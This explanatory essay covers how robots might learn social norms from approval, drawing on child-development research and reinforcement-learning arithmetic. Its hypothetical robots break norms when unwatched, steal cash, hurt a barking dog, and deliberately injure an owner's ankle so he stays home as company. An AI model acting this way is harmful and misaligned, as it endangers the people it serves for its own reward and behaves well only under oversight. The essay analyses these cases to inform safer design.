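# Raising robots like children: learning norms from social feedback, and how far social pressure can keep a machine safe

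## What it means to raise a robot, and what it means to follow a norm

Developmental robotics is the study of robots that acquire skills step by step, through exploration and social contact, on models taken from child development. Most of the work is on physical and perceptual skills such as reaching, grasping and following another person's gaze. Some roboticists propose extending the method to conduct, so that a robot would learn what the people around it allow and forbid much as a child does, from approval, disapproval and time spent with people, instead of following a list of rules programmed in advance. Whether such a robot would keep behaving well is partly an engineering question. It also depends on what it means to follow a norm, which psychologists and philosophers were debating long before developmental robotics began.

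### Turing's child machine

The proposal to educate a machine goes back to Alan Turing (1950). He wanted a computer that could pass the imitation game, in which a judge puts questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He doubted that the program would need more than about a billion binary digits. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could finish it in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a quicker method. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experiences, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and would therefore be easy to program.

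Turing did not expect the first child machine to work. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This is a kind of evolution in which the experimenter's judgement replaces natural selection. It should be faster than natural evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose the next mutation instead of waiting for it.

The simplest teaching in Turing's scheme uses a punishment signal, which makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever came just before it, and a reward signal, which makes a repetition more likely. Neither signal requires the machine to have feelings. Turing taught one such machine a few things this way, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

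Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry little information. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. The teacher therefore needs what Turing called "unemotional" channels, such as a symbolic language. Rewards and punishments teach the machine to obey orders in that language, and the teacher can then do most of the remaining teaching through orders. In Turing's example, the machine treats as well established that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher says is true. From these two facts it derives the order to do its homework, and it starts the homework.

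In Turing's example, the machine starts its homework because its builder has connected every well-established order to the matching action. A machine built this way cannot know an order and ignore it. Machines that learn their conduct from reward alone have no such connection, so they could know a rule and still break it. Turing remarked that learned processes never give completely certain results, and that a teacher will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil, even where he can predict its behaviour to some extent. He was writing about intelligence, not morals, but the teacher's ignorance is also a problem for anyone who hopes to teach morals this way.

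### Building a theory of childhood into a robot

Roboticists took up the programme seriously only around the end of the century. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) describe a method with two aims. One is to test theories of child development by building them into robots and checking whether the robots develop as predicted. The other is to build better robots by using what researchers know about infants.

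Researchers can use robots to test ideas about child development with experiments that are not permitted on babies. One hypothesis is that a newborn's blurred vision helps by keeping the infant from being overwhelmed by detail. To test it, a laboratory could give one robot poor vision that sharpens over time and another sharp vision from the start, then compare how fast they learn. It could also damage a robot's senses on purpose to imitate a disorder.

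Much of this work draws on two psychologists. One of them, Jean Piaget, held that children build their knowledge by acting on the world, in stages that each depend on what the previous one made possible. Infants learn what their own bodies can do by repeating the same movement over and over.

Lev Vygotsky stressed that a child learns to think in the company of people who already can. The idea of scaffolding comes from his work. An adult helps a child with a task that is still too hard, then gradually withdraws the help as the child gains confidence.

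Lungarella and colleagues note that infants are born with many predispositions, including a preference for human faces and speech. A child's mind is therefore not the mostly blank notebook Turing hoped it would be.

Norms seem well suited to this method because they are hard to write down. They cover theft and broken promises, but also how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk (*The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). They differ between communities, and within a community by person and situation. Even a simple household rule, such as knocking before entering a bedroom, has exceptions for fires, toddlers and whoever sleeps there. In *Robots We Like to Live With?!* (2004), Kerstin Dautenhahn argued that a programmer could not account for all this variation in advance, and would also need to know the habits and traditions of each family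 that bought the robot.

Dautenhahn based her idea of socialising robots on how puppies are raised. Dogs learn whom to treat as company during a critical period that lasts until they are about sixteen weeks old. A livestock-guarding dog that spends those weeks among sheep will greet, follow and protect sheep for the rest of its life. Dautenhahn proposed that trainers should socialise a robot in the laboratory in a similar way, after studies of what users want, and that the family should make the fine adjustments at home. This was a proposal, not an experiment. She also says it is easy to guess what sort of home an angry and very aggressive dog grew up in, and by the same analogy, a robot that absorbs the norms of its surroundings will absorb the bad ones too.

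### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning is the modern form of Turing's two signals. An agent (a robot or a program) finds itself in some situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The situation changes and it acts again. Over many rounds the training procedure makes those actions more frequent that led to high totals. The total in question is the return, the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counted for less:

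R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the present action, r₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly rewards lose weight the later they come. A reward five steps further on counts for 59 per cent of its full value when γ is 0.9, but only 3 per cent when γ is 0.5.

Suppose a robot can take an object for an immediate reward of 3, but its owner will scold it five steps later, for a reward of −10. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the scolding counts for about −5.9, so taking the object returns about −2.9 and the robot does better to leave it alone. With γ at 0.5, the same scolding counts for only about −0.3, so the robot does better to take the object.

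Social reward is reward that a designer computes from people's reactions, such as attention, praise or a thumbs-up. (Some designers instead give a robot a need, such as a need for company, that stops driving its behaviour once it is met.) The return has no term for the norm itself. Disapproval enters the return only as a number, and only if somebody notices the act and reacts.

### What a norm is

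A norm, here, is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition simplifies the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out. She holds that people prefer to conform on the condition that they believe both that others conform and that others think they ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever they expected of their neighbours.

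A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly keeps it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of Uganda, went out alone so that nobody could claim a share of the catch. They knew the norm of sharing, and it still affected how they hunted.

Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, use a less demanding definition. They start from patterns of conformity that social pressure or sanctions help to maintain, and leave open what goes on in the minds of those who conform. By this definition, a robot that has stopped interrupting people because they frowned at it already takes part in a norm. If following a norm also requires beliefs about what others think one ought to do, we can't tell from its behavior alone whether the robot is following one.

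A sanction is any reward or penalty that others give in response to someone's conduct, from a frown to exclusion from the group. Most sanctions are mild. When the psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues had people push into queues, only a tenth of the reactions involved material punishment, and the rest were words, looks and gestures.

Socialisation is the process by which a newcomer learns a group's norms from such reactions. Internalisation is the state in which an agent follows a norm for its own sake, even when no sanction can follow. The sociologist Talcott Parsons thought that socialisation normally leads to internalisation. In his account, children take over their parents' values until conformity becomes a need of their own and external sanctions are no longer necessary.

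People's behaviour does not, on the whole, closely match their beliefs about what one ought to do, although it would if Parsons were right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard LaPiere found in 1934 that Americans widely professed hostility to Chinese people but treated them tolerantly in practice. Later studies found other mismatches, and what people believe others think they should do often predicts their conduct better than their own convictions do. Adults also pick up new norms quickly when they marry or change jobs, without being brought up again. Parsons's account may describe how some moral convictions form, but it fails as a general theory of norms. A roboticist who assumes that upbringing will make a robot internalise norms is relying on a process that does not reliably work in people.

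An agent can have or lack three separate things: knowledge of a norm, a motive to keep it, and compliance, meaning conduct that fits it. A vacuum cleaner complies with the norm against reading other people's diaries without knowing that the norm exists. A foreign guest who would gladly take off her shoes, but doesn't know that she should, has the motive without the knowledge. A driver who speeds past a school at night knows the limit but doesn't comply, and children can recite a rule and break it a minute later.

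### Why anyone complies

In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) distinguish three motives for following a norm against one's own interest: fear of punishment, desire for others' esteem, and the wish to meet others' expectations. Only the wish to meet expectations can work without an audience, because punishment and loss of esteem both require that somebody finds out.

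They tested this with 318 students in Rome, paired as strangers. One player could settle for 5 euros each or trust the partner. A trusted partner could keep 14 euros and leave the other with nothing, or take 10 and roll a die that gave the other 12 euros five times out of six. The partners could send a message beforehand, and many promised to roll. In one group, the trusting player would learn what the partner had chosen, and 53.8 per cent of partners rolled. In another, the experimenters revealed a secret option after the messages had been sent. For one euro, a partner could keep the money and let the other player believe that the die had fallen badly. In this group, 32.5 per cent rolled, 20 per cent chose the secret option and 47.5 per cent openly kept everything, compared with 46 per cent who did so in the first group. The similar shares who openly kept everything suggest that those who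 chose the secret option would have rolled had their choice been visible.

Each group had only about forty partners, and those in the group with the exit had promised less often, 43 per cent against 70, before they knew that the exit existed. Since partners who promised were more likely to roll, part of the drop may come from that chance difference. The difference does not affect the other finding, that about a third kept the norm when they could have broken it in secret for a profit of three euros. Andrighetto and colleagues attribute this to partners who accepted that the other player was entitled to expect the roll.

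Biologists look for the same sign in animals. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, behavior motivated by reputation changes when others are watching, while intrinsically motivated behavior persists without onlookers, even when it puts the individual at a disadvantage. Cleaner fish cooperate more when other client fish are watching and cheat more when their partner cannot see them. Researchers can detect this kind of watched compliance without settling what a fish or a robot feels.

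A single inequality puts these motives on one scale. It is a simplification, good for comparing cases and not much else. An agent that knows the norm complies when

p × s + c > g

where p is the chance of being caught, s the cost of the sanction, c the internal cost of the breach and g the gain from it. Fear of punishment and desire for esteem both belong in s, because both depend on p. The wish to meet expectations belongs in c, as does anything else that makes a breach unpleasant in itself.

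Suppose breaking the norm gains the agent 3 and the sanction is 10. An agent with no internal cost complies only if p is above 0.3, so somebody has to catch more than 30% of breaches. An agent with an internal cost of 4 complies even when nobody is watching, because 4 exceeds 3. But if the gain rises to 15, the same agent breaks the norm even when it is certain to be caught, because the sanction and internal cost total only 14. A delayed sanction also deters less, because the agent discounts it.

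If the teacher catches half of all breaches and the gain is again 3, both agents comply. The agent without internal cost weighs 5 against 3, and the other weighs 9 against 3. The teacher sees the same good conduct from both and praises them equally, so he cannot tell which of them he has raised. They behave differently only when p falls below 0.3, so a test to distinguish them must lower the agent's own estimate of p below that level while someone still records what it does.

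## Children who know the rule and break it

Psychologists have some ways to test whether a child cares about a norm or only fears getting caught. They ask the child what the rule is and then set up a situation where the child must give something up to follow it, or they forbid the child to touch a toy and leave the room. Proposals to raise robots like children all borrow from this research, but its findings about children are less reassuring than people who make these proposals tend to assume.

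### Four stickers

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, compared what children say about sharing with what they do. They recruited 102 children aged three to eight at the Boston Museum of Science and gave each of them four scratch-and-sniff stickers in the child's favourite colour. The experimenter told 58 of the children that the stickers were theirs and that they could put any number in an envelope for a child who would visit the museum later. Afterwards, these children said how many stickers another child in the same position should give. Instead of making this choice, the other 44 said how many stickers they themselves should give and guessed how many an earlier visitor had given.

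In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many stickers they would give if they had the chance. The averages, out of four stickers, were these:

| | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |
| Said they should give | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Said another child should give | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Guessed another child had given | 2.82 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
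| Predicted they would give | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |

Children of every age said the norm was to give about two stickers, an equal split, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds gave close to that. Of the three- and four-year-olds who faced the real choice, 70 per cent gave less than they said another child should. The figure was 58 per cent at five and six, and 24 per cent at seven and eight.

Young children kept their stickers even though they said that the rule applied to them too. Expecting other children to be selfish doesn't explain this, since the youngest guessed that the other child had given almost three. That guess may partly be wishful thinking, because they imagined themselves receiving the stickers.

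Poor self-control does not seem to explain why these children break the norm. Smith and colleagues tested self-control with two games. In one, the child had to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. In the other, the child had to obey a toy bear and ignore a toy dragon. Scores on the sun-and-moon game rose with age, but among children of the same age they did not predict sharing. The second study is better evidence against the self-control explanation. A child who intends to share equally and then gives in to temptation should predict that she will give two stickers. The youngest children predicted about one, so they did not expect to follow the norm even though they knew it.

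The children's reasons did change along with their behaviour. After the real choice, only 20 per cent of the youngest group's classifiable explanations mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 47 per cent in the middle group and 81 per cent in the oldest. But when the youngest children only said what they ought to give, 90 per cent of their explanations mentioned fairness or kindness. Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm from the age of three, and that as they get older they give it more weight when following it means giving something up.

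The reasons may not explain the children's choices, though, because the children gave them after choosing. A child who has just kept all four stickers can hardly say she did it to be fair. Reasons and sharing matched so closely in the statistical model (a standardised coefficient of 0.96) that they may be two measures of the same thing. The groups were also small, with only 11 three- and four-year-olds facing the real choice, and the study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up.

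The experimenter watched every choice, so the young children broke the norm in plain view, and nobody scolded them. In the compliance inequality, p was 1 and s was close to zero. Because the older children were also watched, their sharing does not show what they would do alone. They may have cared more than the younger ones about fairness, or about what the experimenter thought of them.

### The happy wrongdoer

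In 1988, the psychologists Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian found a different gap, between knowing that an act is wrong and expecting the wrongdoer to feel bad about it. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the experiments. Children aged four, six and eight heard an illustrated story about a child who thinks of taking sweets from another child who is away. The experimenter asked whether the child was allowed to take them, to check that the listener knew the rule. In one version, the child then took the sweets, and the experimenter asked how that child felt.

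Among four-year-olds, 74 per cent thought the thief would feel good, compared with 40 per cent of six-year-olds and 10 per cent of eight-year-olds (Jambon et al., 2021). Later researchers called this pattern the "happy victimizer". Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020) point out in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* that the same young children expected a bystander who saw somebody get hurt to feel for the victim. The pattern therefore does not come from ignorance of sympathy or regret as such.

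One interpretation is that four-year-olds know the rule and have no motive to keep it. Another is that they have a crude theory of emotion, in which people are happy when they get what they want and unhappy when they don't. If so, a child might feel guilty after stealing but be unable to predict that a thief would. Researchers have observed guilt and shame in two-year-olds, which gives this second interpretation some support. Children also expect bad feelings more often when asked about themselves, although more than half of five- and six-year-olds still said they would feel good.

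Nunner-Winkler and Sodian cite a 2012 analysis by Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer, which pooled 42 studies of people aged four to twenty and found that those who expected wrongdoers to feel guilt or regret generally behaved better. The link was small for helping and sharing, moderate for antisocial behaviour, and about as strong in young children as in older ones.

A German project that followed about 200 children from the age of three or four into adulthood found that children do not simply grow out of the pattern for good at eight. Moral motivation at nine did not predict moral motivation at eighteen. The correlation was slightly negative, at −0.21, though the researchers measured motivation differently at the two ages. In a separate study of 271 business students, between 31 and 49 per cent, depending on the story, chose to break a rule and expected to feel good about it. The researchers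 did not check whether these students accepted the rule, so some may not have thought they were doing wrong.

How adolescents and college students expect a wrongdoer to feel also depends on who is watching. In one experiment, an authority figure in the story misunderstood the offence and praised the wrongdoer, for instance for picking up litter when he had crumpled a classmate's homework. Up to 40 per cent of adolescents and college students then expected the wrongdoer to be happy. In a different study, without an onlooker, fewer than 10 per cent of 13- to 19-year-olds expected a wrongdoer not to feel bad. The two studies used different stories, so the comparison is rough, but mistaken praise seems to change people's expectations considerably.

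Another problem with asking people how they would feel is that their forecasts of guilt are poor evidence of what will happen when there is something to gain. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments from 2013 in which people predicted that they would feel guilty after cheating, but those who cheated felt better than those who had not. A robot's report that it would regret breaking a rule is unlikely to be better evidence.

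### The forbidden toy

In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) left each of 22 preschool children alone with a temptation, which the sticker and story studies did not do. They were testing the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to hold conflicting beliefs and will change one to ease the discomfort.

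A child who wants a toy but is not playing with it has two such beliefs. If an adult has threatened a terrible punishment, the threat explains why the child is holding back, so there is little discomfort to ease. A mild threat is a weaker explanation, and the child can ease the remaining discomfort by deciding that the toy was not so good anyway. Aronson and Carlsmith therefore expected the milder threat to do more to change what the child wanted.

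The experimenter first had the children rate several toys, then told each child not to play with one they had said they really wanted. According to a textbook from Lumen Learning, the mild threat was that the experimenter would be "annoyed" if the child played with it. The experimenter then left. *Insufficient Punishment*, a summary on the website Changing Minds, reports that no child touched the toy under either threat, but the children who had heard the mild threat liked it less afterwards.

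Jonathan Freedman tested whether such a change would last and show in behaviour. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), he forbade children to play with "a very desirable toy", a battery-powered robot, using either a severe or a mild threat, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, those who had obeyed got another chance to play with it, this time without a threat. Most of the boys who had obeyed under the severe threat now played with it, while most of those who had obeyed under the mild threat still left it alone.

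Both groups behaved equally well in the first session, and their behaviour differed only after the sanction was gone. Freedman retested only the children who had resisted, so the mild threat may have weeded out those who wanted the toy most. That cannot explain the 1963 result, because every child in that study resisted.

It is less clear what changed in the mildly threatened children. Aronson and Carlsmith measured how much the children wanted the toy. Wanting it less lowers g, the gain from breaking the rule, which is different from raising c, the internal cost of a breach. A child who has decided that one toy robot is boring may not have accepted that adults can put toys off limits, and the next toy may be more interesting. Freedman's result is consistent with either change. It shows that good conduct outlasted the threat, which is part of what internalisation means, but not that the boys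 had adopted a rule.

The change itself also has more than one explanation. The Lumen Learning textbook presents the 1963 experiment as a test of whether children look at their own behaviour to work out what they like. A child might notice that she is leaving the toy alone, see no great danger in playing with it, and conclude that she can't like it very much. She could reach that conclusion without feeling any discomfort. Under either explanation, the child has to account for her own obedience, and the mild threat works because it is too weak to explain it.

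I would not put much weight on the size of the effect. A sample of 22 is small, and both experiments used a single prohibition on a toy, which is very different from norms about honesty or harm. A mild threat also has to be strong enough to stop the child from playing with the toy, because a child who plays anyway has no obedience to explain.

### Willing and grudging obedience

Freedman had to wait weeks to tell the two groups of boys apart. Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist who studied how conscience forms in small children, looked for a sign that an observer could see while the parent was still in the room. She distinguished two kinds of compliance. In committed compliance, children take up a parent's request as if it were their own idea and carry on without reminders. In situational compliance, they cooperate but need constant prompting.

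Her team observed young children whose mothers asked them to tidy up toys after playing and, in a separate situation, told them not to touch some attractive toys within easy reach. For each short stretch of the session, observers recorded whether the child complied willingly, complied only because the mother kept insisting, or refused. At another point the mother left, and the researchers watched whether the child followed the rule while alone.

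Children who showed more committed compliance with their mothers tended to behave better when their mothers were out of the room. Situational compliance was not as strong a sign of this. For example, a child who puts away every brick after six reminders has obeyed, but largely because of the reminders.

These are correlations, and children differ in temperament. A timid child, or one with good self-control, may find it easier both to comply willingly and to leave a forbidden shelf alone, whatever the parents do. So the studies do not establish that a warm or gentle upbringing causes internalisation. The measurement is still useful to roboticists, because the amount of prompting a robot needs is easy to record and more informative than whether it completed the task. It can still mislead, since a machine may learn to act before the reminders come just to avoid them.

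### Inherited or learned

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what mental equipment a child needs to learn and follow norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people inherit mental machinery specifically for norms. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, sets out their model in order to argue against it. One part of the machinery detects behaviour that signals a norm, infers the rule and passes it to a second part. The second part stores the rule, motivates the child to keep it, detects when others break it and produces an urge to punish them. The rules come from the child's community, so one child may learn to take his hat off indoors and another to keep it on. But in this model, the store and the motives attached to it are products of natural selection.

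Supporters of the inherited view point out that all human societies have norms and that children adopt them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet fails to do something the way an adult did it. People also follow norms when they gain nothing by it, as when they tip at a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes doesn't dispute most of these facts, but she disputes that they show an inherited mechanism. Reading and writing are very important in many societies, yet they are too recent for people to have evolved a mechanism for them. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation may arrive at similar solutions. Early learning would suggest an inherited mechanism only if children had too little information to learn from, and they have a great deal. Adults teach them to share and help, and reveal their attitudes in casual remarks about other people.

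She also has evidence that fits the inherited model badly. People of all ages confuse what a group requires with what is merely common in it, a mistake that a mechanism built to pick out requirements should not keep making. When children between 4 and 13 heard that a group usually listens to one kind of music, they disapproved of a member who listened to another, and gave reasons such as that it was "not allowed". Brain studies also suggest that people learn from agreement and disagreement with a group much as they learn from money or electric shocks, through the same general reward system.

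In Heyes's own account, norm-following begins with this kind of ordinary learning. Her example is a Victorian child who has to stand up whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because adults smile at children who do. After many repetitions, the child associates the sensation of standing up in that situation with the smiles, so it becomes pleasant even when the child doesn't expect a smile. Habit can also lead the child to stand without any enjoyment. Later, through conversation, children learn to think about what is allowed and forbidden, and to feel guilt and indignation. Heyes calls this later capacity a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that children build through social contact, much as they learn to read.

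She thinks children inherit something more modest: good general learning and memory, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a strong sensitivity to social rewards. Her objections weaken the case for inherited norm machinery but don't rule it out, and she offers her account as a hypothesis to test against the older one.

One can go further and treat approval and disapproval as plain reinforcement, and a norm as only a regularity in behaviour that they maintain. This view is attractive because learning from approval and disapproval can be safer and easier than learning from consequences. A scolding teaches a child not to eat a poisonous mushroom with much less harm than the mushroom would do. A farmer whose crop fails may never find out which of his mistakes ruined it, but an experienced neighbour can frown while he is still making the mistake. The frown is useful only if the neighbour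 wants the crop to succeed, because approval from someone with other interests will teach the farmer other things.

A roboticist's work would differ under these accounts. If Sripada and Stich are right, a robot could learn the content of norms from its upbringing, but its designers would have to build in the motive to follow them. Without that motive, it could learn every rule in the house and have no reason of its own to follow any of them. (The AI researcher Steven Byrnes's theory of innate social drives also relies on what is present before upbringing starts.) If Heyes is right, designers would have less to build in but would need to teach the robot far more. The robot would also be likely to mistake what people commonly do for what they ought to do. For example, in a household where everyone reads each other's messages, it would learn that this is fine.

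A reinforcement-learning agent trained like Heyes's Victorian child would learn to assign value to standing up because it predicts smiles. If the smiles stopped while the agent was still learning, it would lower that value and eventually stay in its chair. Its designers could prevent this by switching off learning after training, but then it couldn't correct its bad habits either. A person may go on enjoying a good habit long after the smiles stop, but Heyes's example doesn't show that a machine would.

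Westra and Andrews suspect that it is a mistake to look for a single mechanism behind norm-following. They think that people keep different norms for different reasons, and that the mechanisms also vary from person to person. The same person might queue out of habit, tip to avoid embarrassment and keep promises out of conviction. If machines are similar, a robot that keeps one norm in an unwatched test could still break another.

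Freedman found that a mild threat had a more lasting effect than a severe one in keeping boys away from a forbidden toy. This is awkward for the plain reinforcement view in particular. If disapproval simply suppresses whatever it follows or threatens, a heavier threat should work at least as well as a light one, and for as long. The boys given the mild threat seem to have asked themselves, in some form, why they had obeyed, which a simple reward learner would not do. To an agent that only adds up its return, a mild threat is just a smaller penalty, so gentle treatment would not make it internalise anything unless somebody had also built in whatever the boys were using. The result for severe threats carries over to machines more easily because it needs no special psychology. Strong outside pressure can get complete obedience from a pupil who will break the rule as soon as the pressure is off.

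## A robot given a need for company

The roboticists Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed in *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI* (2018) that designers should build a need for company into a robot before its upbringing starts. A robot with this need would lose something it values whenever people turned away from it, so it would have a reason to treat them well even if nobody set out to punish it. The paper is probably the fullest statement of how a robot might learn right and wrong as a child does. It is a roadmap of what researchers would have to build and try, and it reports no experiment.

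### Acceptable instead of ethical

Rolf, Crook and Steil ask which behaviour is socially acceptable rather than which is ethical. Much of the debate about machine ethics concerns dilemmas, such as whom a car with failed brakes should hit. People disagree about these, so a robot can't learn an agreed answer from the people around it. But it can observe whether they tolerate what it does, and that covers most of what a household robot needs to know, such as when to be quiet and what to leave alone.

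This makes the learning problem easier, but it lowers the standard. If everyone in an office bullies the trainee, a robot that joins in has correctly learned what is acceptable there.

Rolf and Crook had already worked out part of the idea in *What if*, for robots that set themselves goals their designers never foresaw. Suppose an owner tells a household robot to fetch cash from the bank. The robot may have no concept of property, because at home it has always taken any object its owner wanted. If it can't withdraw the money, it may steal it. A designer could add a rule against theft, but Rolf and Crook, like Dautenhahn, doubt that anyone can foresee every situation that needs a rule. Some situations leave no harmless option, and a long list of rules is hard to keep consistent. The rules would also reflect the designers' preferences, which may differ from those of the people the robot lives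 with.

One proposal is to have the robot estimate how much reward a future situation will bring. Some of the reward is self-centred, such as from avoiding damage and staying charged. The rest is social and comes from acceptance, empathy and obedience. The robot applies the same estimate to its own ideas and to other people's instructions. If someone ordered it to steal, it would predict some reward for obeying and, if the method works as intended, a larger loss from being rejected afterwards.

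A robot with nothing to do might predict that a cake would please its owner, and bake one. It might also notice that the neighbours' barking dog annoys him, and injure the dog to keep it quiet. The robot would learn from the owner's horror, but only after it had hurt the dog.

### How company could discourage harm

The 2018 roadmap starts with detecting company. Faces and voices alone are weak evidence, because a television provides both. Mutual gaze is better evidence, because someone who looks back at the robot is probably paying attention to it. Another good sign is a response to the robot's own actions. If someone repeatedly waves back when the robot waves, the robot very likely has company.

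A robot given a need for company treats company as a reward and its loss as a penalty. When it talks over someone, the person turns away and stops making eye contact or answering, so the reward stops. When it injures someone, the person leaves, and others may leave too. The same process can therefore teach the robot not to interrupt people and not to injure them, without anyone having to decide on a punishment.

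Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for each time step it has company, and the discount factor is 0.99. If a listener turns away for the next ten steps, the robot loses about 9.5. If an injury keeps everyone away for the next thousand steps, it loses about 99. The robot has roughly ten times as much reason to avoid the injury, although nobody told it which is worse.

However, the robot's penalty for hurting people depends on how long they stay away, which may have little to do with how badly it hurt them. A bedridden patient can't leave. If a care robot handles her roughly, her face is still in view, and she may speak to it more than before to ask it to stop. By the signs above, that counts as company. The designers would have to teach the robot separately to tell a plea from a chat.

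The roadmap adds language as a way to teach a robot which acts it must never try. A robot can't learn from people's reactions that it shouldn't push someone down the stairs unless it has already pushed someone. People have to tell it beforehand, through what Turing called an "unemotional" channel. But a robot that learns from reward also needs a reason to obey. The need for company gives it that reason only if it expects to lose company when it disobeys.

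Rolf, Crook and Steil also want the robot to form bonds, so that some people's disapproval matters more to it than others'. Otherwise, a stranger could correct the robot as effectively as the family it lives with. To form bonds, the robot must remember its past relations with people. Without that memory, a robot that offended someone would lose that person's company only until they came back into the room, and the next meeting would start afresh.

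### When harm pays

The main difficulty with this design is what Rolf, Crook and Steil call compensation. The return is a sum, so a large enough gain in one part of it can make up for a loss in another. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, company on every step from now on is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Suppose the robot could get constant company, worth 100, by harming someone once, for a penalty of 50. It might injure its owner's ankle, for example, so that he has to stay at home. Its return would be 100 − 50 = 50. If it behaved decently, the owner would go to work and the robot would have company on 40 per cent of steps, for a lower return of 40.

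The designer could raise the penalty for the injury to 70, and causing harm would then be worth only 30 to the robot. But the penalty needed depends on how far ahead the robot plans. With a discount factor of 0.999, constant company is worth 1,000 and company on 40 per cent of steps is worth 400, so the robot would do better by causing harm if the penalty were below 600.

The result changes if the robot's need for company can be satisfied. Suppose company beyond 40 per cent of steps brings no further reward. With the discount factor at 0.99 again, the injury returns 40 − 50 = −10, while decent conduct still returns 40, so the robot gains nothing by keeping its owner at home.

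The robot can again gain from doing harm if decent conduct doesn't satisfy its need for company. Suppose people ignore the robot however well it behaves, and it can get their company through a harm that subtracts only 30 from the 40 it gains. The harm then leaves it with a net gain of 40 − 30 = 10, while decent conduct gains it nothing.

| | Return from harm | Return from decent conduct |
|---|---|---|
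| More company is always better; harm costs 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Company on 40% of steps is enough; harm costs 50 | −10 | 40 |
| Company on 40% of steps is enough; decency brings none; harm costs 30 | 10 | 0 |

Because the need for company can be fully met, it limits how much the robot can gain from harm, in this case to 40. That gain is largest when people neglect the robot. A designer can outweigh it by setting the penalty for every serious harm above 40, but the robot has other needs too. If a single harm brings it both company and a charged battery, the two gains add up and may exceed the penalty. Satiable needs therefore reduce the compensation problem without removing it.

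A designer also can't fix everything by choosing the numbers more carefully. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate found that a reward consisting of one number that depends only on the present step cannot express most tasks with several objectives. A satiable need doesn't fit this form easily either, because the value of another minute of company depends on how much the robot has already had.

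### Experiments with needs, but without people

Rolf, Crook and Steil do not appear to have tested a need for company since. Crook has written a book on virtue and robots, *Rise of the Moral Machine*. Rolf has worked on how an agent should weigh one need against another, which is directly relevant to the compensation problem.

Rolf's method scores each need separately and then combines the scores in a way that gives most weight to the need that is worst off. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021), in *Priority-objective reinforcement learning*, added a threshold for each need, and reported that rival methods depended strongly on the exact rewards a designer chose. For two needs, the agent tries to make this value as high as possible:

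V = −[exp(−(V₁ − c₁)) + exp(−(V₂ − c₂))]

V₁ and V₂ are the agent's expected returns on the two needs, and c₁ and c₂ are their thresholds. When an expected return falls below its threshold, its exponential term grows rapidly and soon outweighs everything else, so a surplus on the other need can hardly make up for it.

*Getting Priorities Right* (Al-Husaini and Rolf, 2022) tried this on simulated agents moving around a grid. Moving used up energy, and some squares damaged the agent's health. The agents also received a curiosity reward for visiting squares they had rarely seen. Each agent started in a corner with modest resources nearby, and the richest squares lay further away, past dangerous ones. Some agents added up their rewards, while others used the formula.

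Al-Husaini and Rolf tested four set-ups, with a small or large grid and with energy and health combined or separate, and ran each ten times for 100,000 steps. The agents that added up their rewards had a significantly negative total on their first need (energy, or energy and health combined) 44 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 10 per cent for the agents that used the formula. These agents found the rich squares at least about as well as the others did, so they didn't achieve this by staying in the corner.

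The comparison may make the formula look better than it is. Curiosity could add nearly 8 to the reward on a single step, while a move used only 0.1 in energy, and Al-Husaini and Rolf report no runs that gave curiosity less weight. A better-tuned sum might have done less badly, although the need to tune it is part of their objection to it. The experiment shows that an agent can explore without neglecting itself, but there were no people on the grid, so it doesn't show that the agent would treat anyone else well.

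The ankle example illustrates what the formula might do with people. Suppose "not harming anyone" is a second need beside company, and the returns are divided by ten for readability. Injuring the owner's ankle then gives 10 for company and −5 for not harming, while decent conduct gives 4 and 0. With both thresholds at zero, the injury scores about −148 and decent conduct about −1. The robot therefore doesn't injure its owner, even though more company is always better in this version.

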